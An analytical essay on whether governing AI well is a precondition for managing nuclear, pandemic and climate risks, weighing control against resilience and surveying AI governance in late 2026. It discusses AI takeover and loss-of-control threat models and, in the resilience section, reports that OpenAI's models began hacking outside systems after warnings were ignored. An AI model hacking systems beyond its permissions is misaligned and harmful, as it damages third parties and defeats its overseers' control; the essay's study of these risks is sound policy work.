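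Much therefore depends on whether AI could end the dangerous period. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, judged the arguments that don't appeal to AI too weak, and in a later paper he set aside the AI argument as too large to settle there. In the usual version of that argument, a superintelligence, or a government that controlled one, could watch every laboratory and stop any dangerous project. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a forum post about runaway nanomachines, describes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AGI Nanny" that would look after humanity while it developed such technologies. Such control could keep risk very low for a very long time, which treaties and richer voters probably could not do. But anything with that much power could also impose a permanent tyranny, which might itself be an existential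 catastrophe.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that nobody should be very confident that humans will die out within a billion years, and that even a constant risk may be much lower than he supposes. If the constant risk were lower, removing each percentage point of it would be more valuable, though removing a given fraction f would still be worth fv. The point about confidence weakens his case more. If there were only a 1% chance that risk would fall as in his 160-century example, and otherwise it stayed constant, the same cut would be worth about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times as much as under constant risk alone.

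The expectation that AI will end the time of perils strengthens the case for being careful with it. Suppose a safe superintelligence would lower the risk to 0.01% per century, giving humanity an expected future of about 10,000 more centuries. With b at 0.07% and p at 10%, a year's delay would shorten that expected future by about six centuries, almost entirely because another catastrophe might happen first. Lowering p by one percentage point would add about 100 centuries.

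### Problems that arrive too early

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that people only need to make AI safe and can then leave everything else to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they describe "grand challenges" that would accompany a rapid advance in AI, including AI takeover, new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and AI that makes it harder for people to work out what is true.

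Some of these challenges would arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence could help. An AI could help design a new weapon without being capable or safe enough to run the defence against it. Bostrom agrees that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall, and takes this as a reason to get through the period quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same danger as a reason to prepare beforehand. The two responses are compatible, but hurrying towards superintelligence leaves less time to prepare.

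Other challenges are best addressed before they arise. Countries and companies all have some reason to agree to share power while nobody knows which of them will lead in AI, but a clear leader would have much less reason to do so. New institutions also take years to build, and early decisions, such as who owns resources in space, could set precedents that are hard to change. A superintelligence might later write a fairer agreement, but only if the country or company that had taken the lead wanted one.

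Faster technology would make such decisions harder because people can't think faster to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, which would leave people a tenth of the time to respond. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

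MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal by then, but expect human brains and official schedules to remain a bottleneck. They suggest building tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice now, and removing rules that would needlessly stop governments from using them. They also want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group can easily take control. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, they want to speed up the helpful parts of AI rather than all of it.

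### Help that people have to accept

Vaccines and power lines designed by a superintelligence would still have to wait for trials and permits. Nuclear disarmament would be harder. Even if a superintelligence invented an excellent way to check that every country had disarmed, nine governments would have to agree to give up weapons that they believe keep them safe. The superintelligence might persuade them or offer them something better in exchange. If it forced them, people would have lost control over one of the most important decisions they could make.

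How much AI helps people may therefore depend on how much authority they give it. Growiec and Prettner expect businesses and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, because waiting for slower humans would hold back growth and leave them behind their competitors. They also expect this to be irreversible. A superintelligence with that much authority might solve other problems quickly, but people could not correct it if they had been wrong about its goals. One that only gave advice would be safer but slower, and people would ignore some of its advice.

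Delaying superintelligence also postpones its benefits less when institutions are slow to prepare for it, provided they start before it arrives. Suppose hospitals and regulators need ten years to get ready for treatments designed by a superintelligence, and they start now. Patients would get the treatments in ten years whether the superintelligence arrived in five years or ten. If the preparations began only when it arrived, patients would get the treatments in fifteen years with the earlier arrival and twenty with the later one.

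## Is governing AI well a precondition for managing other global problems?

Badly governed AI might weaken hospitals and governments before a superintelligence could help them. The precondition argument is that, because of this risk, people can manage other global problems well only if they govern AI well.

### The argument and its premises

Few people set the argument out in full, but it needs three premises:

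- AI will shape the power, knowledge and institutions that people use against every large problem.
- Badly governed AI would turn these against the task or put them out of reach.
- No other route would work in time.

AI's growing influence is the easiest part of the argument to accept. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records that in May the American military agreed with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. But influence alone doesn't make good governance a precondition for managing other problems, since electricity also affects work on every large problem and nobody says that disarmament has to wait for better electricity regulation. The argument therefore also needs the claim that governing AI badly would do serious damage.

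AI could make global problems harder to manage if, for example, a dictator used it to find and silence doctors who report an outbreak. People could also miss out on AI's benefits because nobody with a good system has a reason to provide them. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that humanity will miss the promised gains on its present course, because the forces driving AI would not deliver them. A company can probably earn more by automating office work than by designing vaccines for diseases that nobody has caught yet.

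The claim about time is the hardest to defend. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, the same panel thinks governments can still set up effective global governance of AI but may not have long to do it. That makes governing AI urgent, but the argument also requires that nothing else would work against the other problems. Governments could stockpile masks or give up plans for a quick nuclear launch whatever happens to AI.

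The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI poses policy challenges and "also makes solving those challenges progressively harder". This resembles the precondition argument, but they meant the challenges of AI itself, which change faster than governments can write rules. They came closer to the precondition argument when they added that AI shifts the global balance of power and so complicates the politics of governing it. This point plausibly extends to other global problems, since the same governments negotiate over nuclear weapons, pathogens and emissions, but Bremmer and Suleyman did not argue that it does.

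### How much the argument claims

In its strictest form, the argument is that people have almost no chance of managing other global problems if they govern AI badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are committed to something like this, because they expect an unsafe superintelligence to leave nobody alive to manage anything. But preventing any catastrophe that could end civilisation is a precondition in this sense, since nobody would be governing AI well after an all-out nuclear war either. The strict version distinguishes AI from these other risks only if bad governance of AI would defeat efforts against nuclear war, disease and warming even if AI never took over.

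A weaker version of the claim is that governing AI well would do more for the other problems than any other single step. 80,000 Hours holds something close to this view, since it ranks AI first and thinks AI might affect every other issue on its list. The weaker claim depends on how much people can improve AI governance and how much good governance would help.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 60% chance of managing its other problems if it governs AI well and a 20% chance if it governs AI badly. Good governance makes an enormous difference here, but it isn't strictly necessary, because 20% is not zero. If ten years of diplomacy raised the chance of good AI governance by 5 percentage points, the chance of managing the other problems would rise by 5% of 40 points, or 2 points. A campaign against quick-launch plans that added 3 points for the same effort would be more useful.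 If the diplomacy raised the chance of good AI governance by 10 points, it would add 4 points and win. (The sum leaves out the lower risk from AI itself, which is a separate reason for the diplomacy.)

The most modest version of the claim is that governing AI well is one helpful step among many. Jia and Wang take roughly this view, suggesting that Chinese and American work on AI safety standards could build trust for other global challenges. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told UN News (2026) that AI could speed up progress on health, hunger, learning and climate if people used it well. This version requires only that governing AI do more good than harm, counting any delay the rules cause to useful AI as a harm.

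### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Governments could make nuclear war less likely without any agreement on AI. Russia and the United States could negotiate new limits on their warheads, and each could decide to wait for confirmation of an attack before retaliating. Governing AI well would also help by keeping unreliable software out of warning systems and by calming fears that a rival is about to pull ahead.

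The strict version would become plausible for disarmament if AI began to threaten second-strike capability. A government that feared a rival could find its remaining missiles would not agree to reduce their number, so limits on AI-assisted tracking might have to come first. Missile defence created a similar problem. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting missile defences on the same day as an agreement restricting missiles, because neither wanted to limit its missiles while the other was free to build defences against them. When the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty to cut warheads. Arms control can therefore depend on governing a related technology, but only once that technology looks able to neutralise the deterrent.

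Engineered pandemics provide the strongest argument that AI governance is the most useful single step. The specialists and forecasters surveyed in 2025 expected safeguards to remove nearly all of the risk that AI had added. But those safeguards combined controls on AI models with checks on people who order synthetic DNA, and the survey doesn't show how much of the expected reduction came from each. Checks on DNA orders also stop people who never used AI.

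The strict version fails even here. AI governance does nothing to stop a natural virus from jumping from animals to people, and good enough ventilation, masks and vaccines could contain an engineered one. If somebody publishes the weights of a model that is very good at designing pathogens, governments can't recall the weights. Governments would then have to manage the danger even though AI had already been badly governed, and those other defences would matter even more.

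For climate change, only the modest version of the claim holds. A carbon price would work even under bad AI rules, and power lines would still need to be built whatever the rules were. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, points out that climate change has decades of mature science and international institutions behind it. Project Syndicate's *Governing the Unknown* warned in 2023 that AI and other risks could destabilise civilisation long before climate change does. That is a reason to start on AI soon, but not to postpone climate work until AI is well governed. Waiting would do lasting damage, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime would stay in the air for centuries.

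### Smallpox and the ozone layer

People have solved global problems before without governing AI, even while the great powers were enemies. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and it donated huge quantities of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified campaign, which began in 1967. The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

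Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty limits the chemicals responsible for the hole. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have stopped making or using about 99% of the chemicals covered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the protocol among the institutions that now deal with climate change, since many of those chemicals warm the planet.

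A defender of the precondition argument can reply that both successes came before powerful AI, so they show that AI governance was unnecessary then, but not that it will remain so. This is correct, but the successes depended partly on conditions that powerful AI would not have changed, such as smallpox's lack of an animal host and the fact that substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were within reach. Smallpox also had an easily recognised rash and a vaccine that survived tropical heat. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

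AI could have a greater effect on whether a solution lasts. Keeping smallpox eradicated, for example, might depend on governing AI, although eradicating it in the 1970s did not. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered by post for about $100,000. If AI helped someone do the same with smallpox, the disease could return to a world that has mostly stopped vaccinating against it.

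Governments have also cooperated on other global problems since AI became prominent, without waiting for an AI treaty. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and a treaty to protect life in the high seas came into force in January 2026. This is fairly weak evidence about the future, because AI had not yet changed the balance of power much, and a signed treaty is only the start of solving a problem.

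### What AI governance needs from everything else

Governing AI well also depends on how other global problems are managed. In its introduction to a collection of essays on AI, Chatham House, a British research institute, observes that conflict and competition between countries will shape the technology in some ways and cooperation will shape it in others. According to Bremmer and Suleyman, China and the United States each fear a rival's lead in AI more than they fear the technology, so each regards a pause to assess the risks as unilateral disarmament. Chin accordingly suggests that stopping an AI race from ending in war depends more on managing relations between states than on managing the development of AI.

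A war between the two countries would probably end any serious cooperation on AI. If they fought over Taiwan, the world could lose much of its supply of advanced chips, which might slow AI development. But each government would want to use the AI it already had as quickly as possible, and officials who asked for more safety tests would have trouble getting others to listen.

A pandemic could do similar damage less visibly. In March 2020, the United States and Russia paused inspections of each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty because of COVID-19. They had not agreed on how to restart them when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the inspections never resumed. An AI treaty that relied on foreign inspectors visiting data centres could fail in the same way. Sensors that worked without visitors would make it more robust.

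AI governance needs competent states too. A regulator has to hire people who understand the newest models, and a government distracted by famine or civil war can't do that. AI governance also needs some agreement about facts. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that scientific panels on climate and biodiversity have helped spur action when they combined scientific independence with political legitimacy, and that such bodies lose authority without that balance.

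States can begin governing AI before they are fully at peace, and can work toward peace before AI is fully governed, because both come in degrees. Enemies have often managed limited cooperation, including on dangerous technology. Less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The United States also told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, since Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Rendall and colleagues cite this precedent to propose that states share methods for keeping AI under control. They expect other states to adopt a method that works, because a government gains nothing from an AI that disobeys it.

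This mutual dependence weakens the case for treating AI governance as a precondition for managing all other global problems. It is at least as reasonable to call avoiding a great-power war a precondition for governing AI. A large war would almost certainly wreck AI governance, and it is much less certain that badly governed AI would cause a large war.

### Resilience instead of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience to catastrophic risks rather than deal with them mainly by controlling AI. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from any source and recover from it.

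Bioterrorism is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Terrorists will probably find some use for AI, they write, but that no more makes bioterrorism an AI risk than the internet made it an internet risk. Governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, and Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome it if fear of AI made them spend more. But they think it would be "highly counterproductive" to relabel old dangers as AI risks and concentrate on AI-specific measures.

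They also doubt that control would last. Nuclear proliferation is difficult to prevent, but a bomb at least needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 follow-up, argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the techniques are well known and freely available models are only months behind the best. Controls would have to become steadily more intrusive, perhaps including licences for each new model and limits on where researchers may travel. If controls then failed after a breakthrough made training cheap, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

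Proposals for biology include better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get past these defences. All of these would help even if AI were useless to attackers. If resilience reduces the other risks directly, the claim that only governing AI would work in time is false.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker for loss of control. They expect dangerous systems to fail early tests in unimportant settings, after which their developers would shut them down and redesign them. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how a developer could instead ignore early warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The hacks were still far from a catastrophe,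 and better computer security, a resilience measure, would have stopped some of them.

Resilience also requires more from governments than control does, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, while protecting every hospital, school and power grid takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the American government does badly. Restricting a new model might give defenders a few extra months, which are worth having if they use them. Controls and resilience can therefore work together for biological and cyber risks.

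There is more conflict over who should have powerful AI. Bremmer and Suleyman think global rules must have no gaps, because one dangerous model released anywhere could spread everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defending against a superintelligence in this way requires concentrating power over AI, but defending against people who misuse AI requires spreading it out. They see no compromise that avoids this tension. If they are right, strict controls could protect people from one kind of existential catastrophe while making permanent tyranny easier.

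The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (May 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let American officials examine new models for security risks before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) urged Donald Trump to publish the framework for such reviews and objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access. Officials who see a dangerous ability early can warn hospitals and banks, but they could also keep it for their own use. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't check which they have done.

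A defender of the precondition argument can answer that governing AI well includes putting checks on those in charge. That is fair, but it makes the precondition harder to meet. Governments would have to control dangerous systems tightly, share the benefits and limit their own power, all before AI changed the balance of power between them.

### AI governance in late 2026

No single body governs AI. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2024 that many overlapping institutions would govern it, as they do climate change, partly because rivalry between great powers would prevent a more unified system. It warned that such a system can leave gaps and let countries choose whichever forum suits them.

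American policy relies on promises by companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

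The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, but has delayed much of it. An amendment in force since July postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* observes that the act does not directly address human extinction, though it requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system safely. That requirement has also been delayed. Separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

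China already has binding rules on some uses of AI, including a requirement to label AI-generated content. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh include this proposal among the efforts towards a global framework, and they favour putting the UN at the framework's centre.

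The UN has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July and will next meet in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities, and that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, and that the new co-chairs must seek common ground before a UN review in September 2027. The United States may be the largest obstacle, since its delegation rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption,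 Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Little existing AI governance aims to reduce other global risks, and the part that does mostly addresses misuse. American reviewers look for abilities that threaten national security. Under a code of practice for the AI Act, developers of the most capable models agree to assess whether their systems could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These measures might prevent a pandemic, so existing AI governance does more about pandemics than about other global risks.

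AI governance does much less for the climate. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy training takes, but doesn't limit it. The UN panel's seven subjects include health, agriculture and the environment. It could advise governments on using AI in these areas, but it can't fund a vaccine factory or approve a power line.

Current AI governance almost entirely leaves out nuclear risk. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the UN limited both its panel and its Dialogue to non-military uses. The Act's safety rules would eventually apply to an AI program that screened job applicants in Paris, but not to one that helped a general interpret a missile warning. For nuclear uses of AI, the world still relies on governments' own pledges to keep humans in control.
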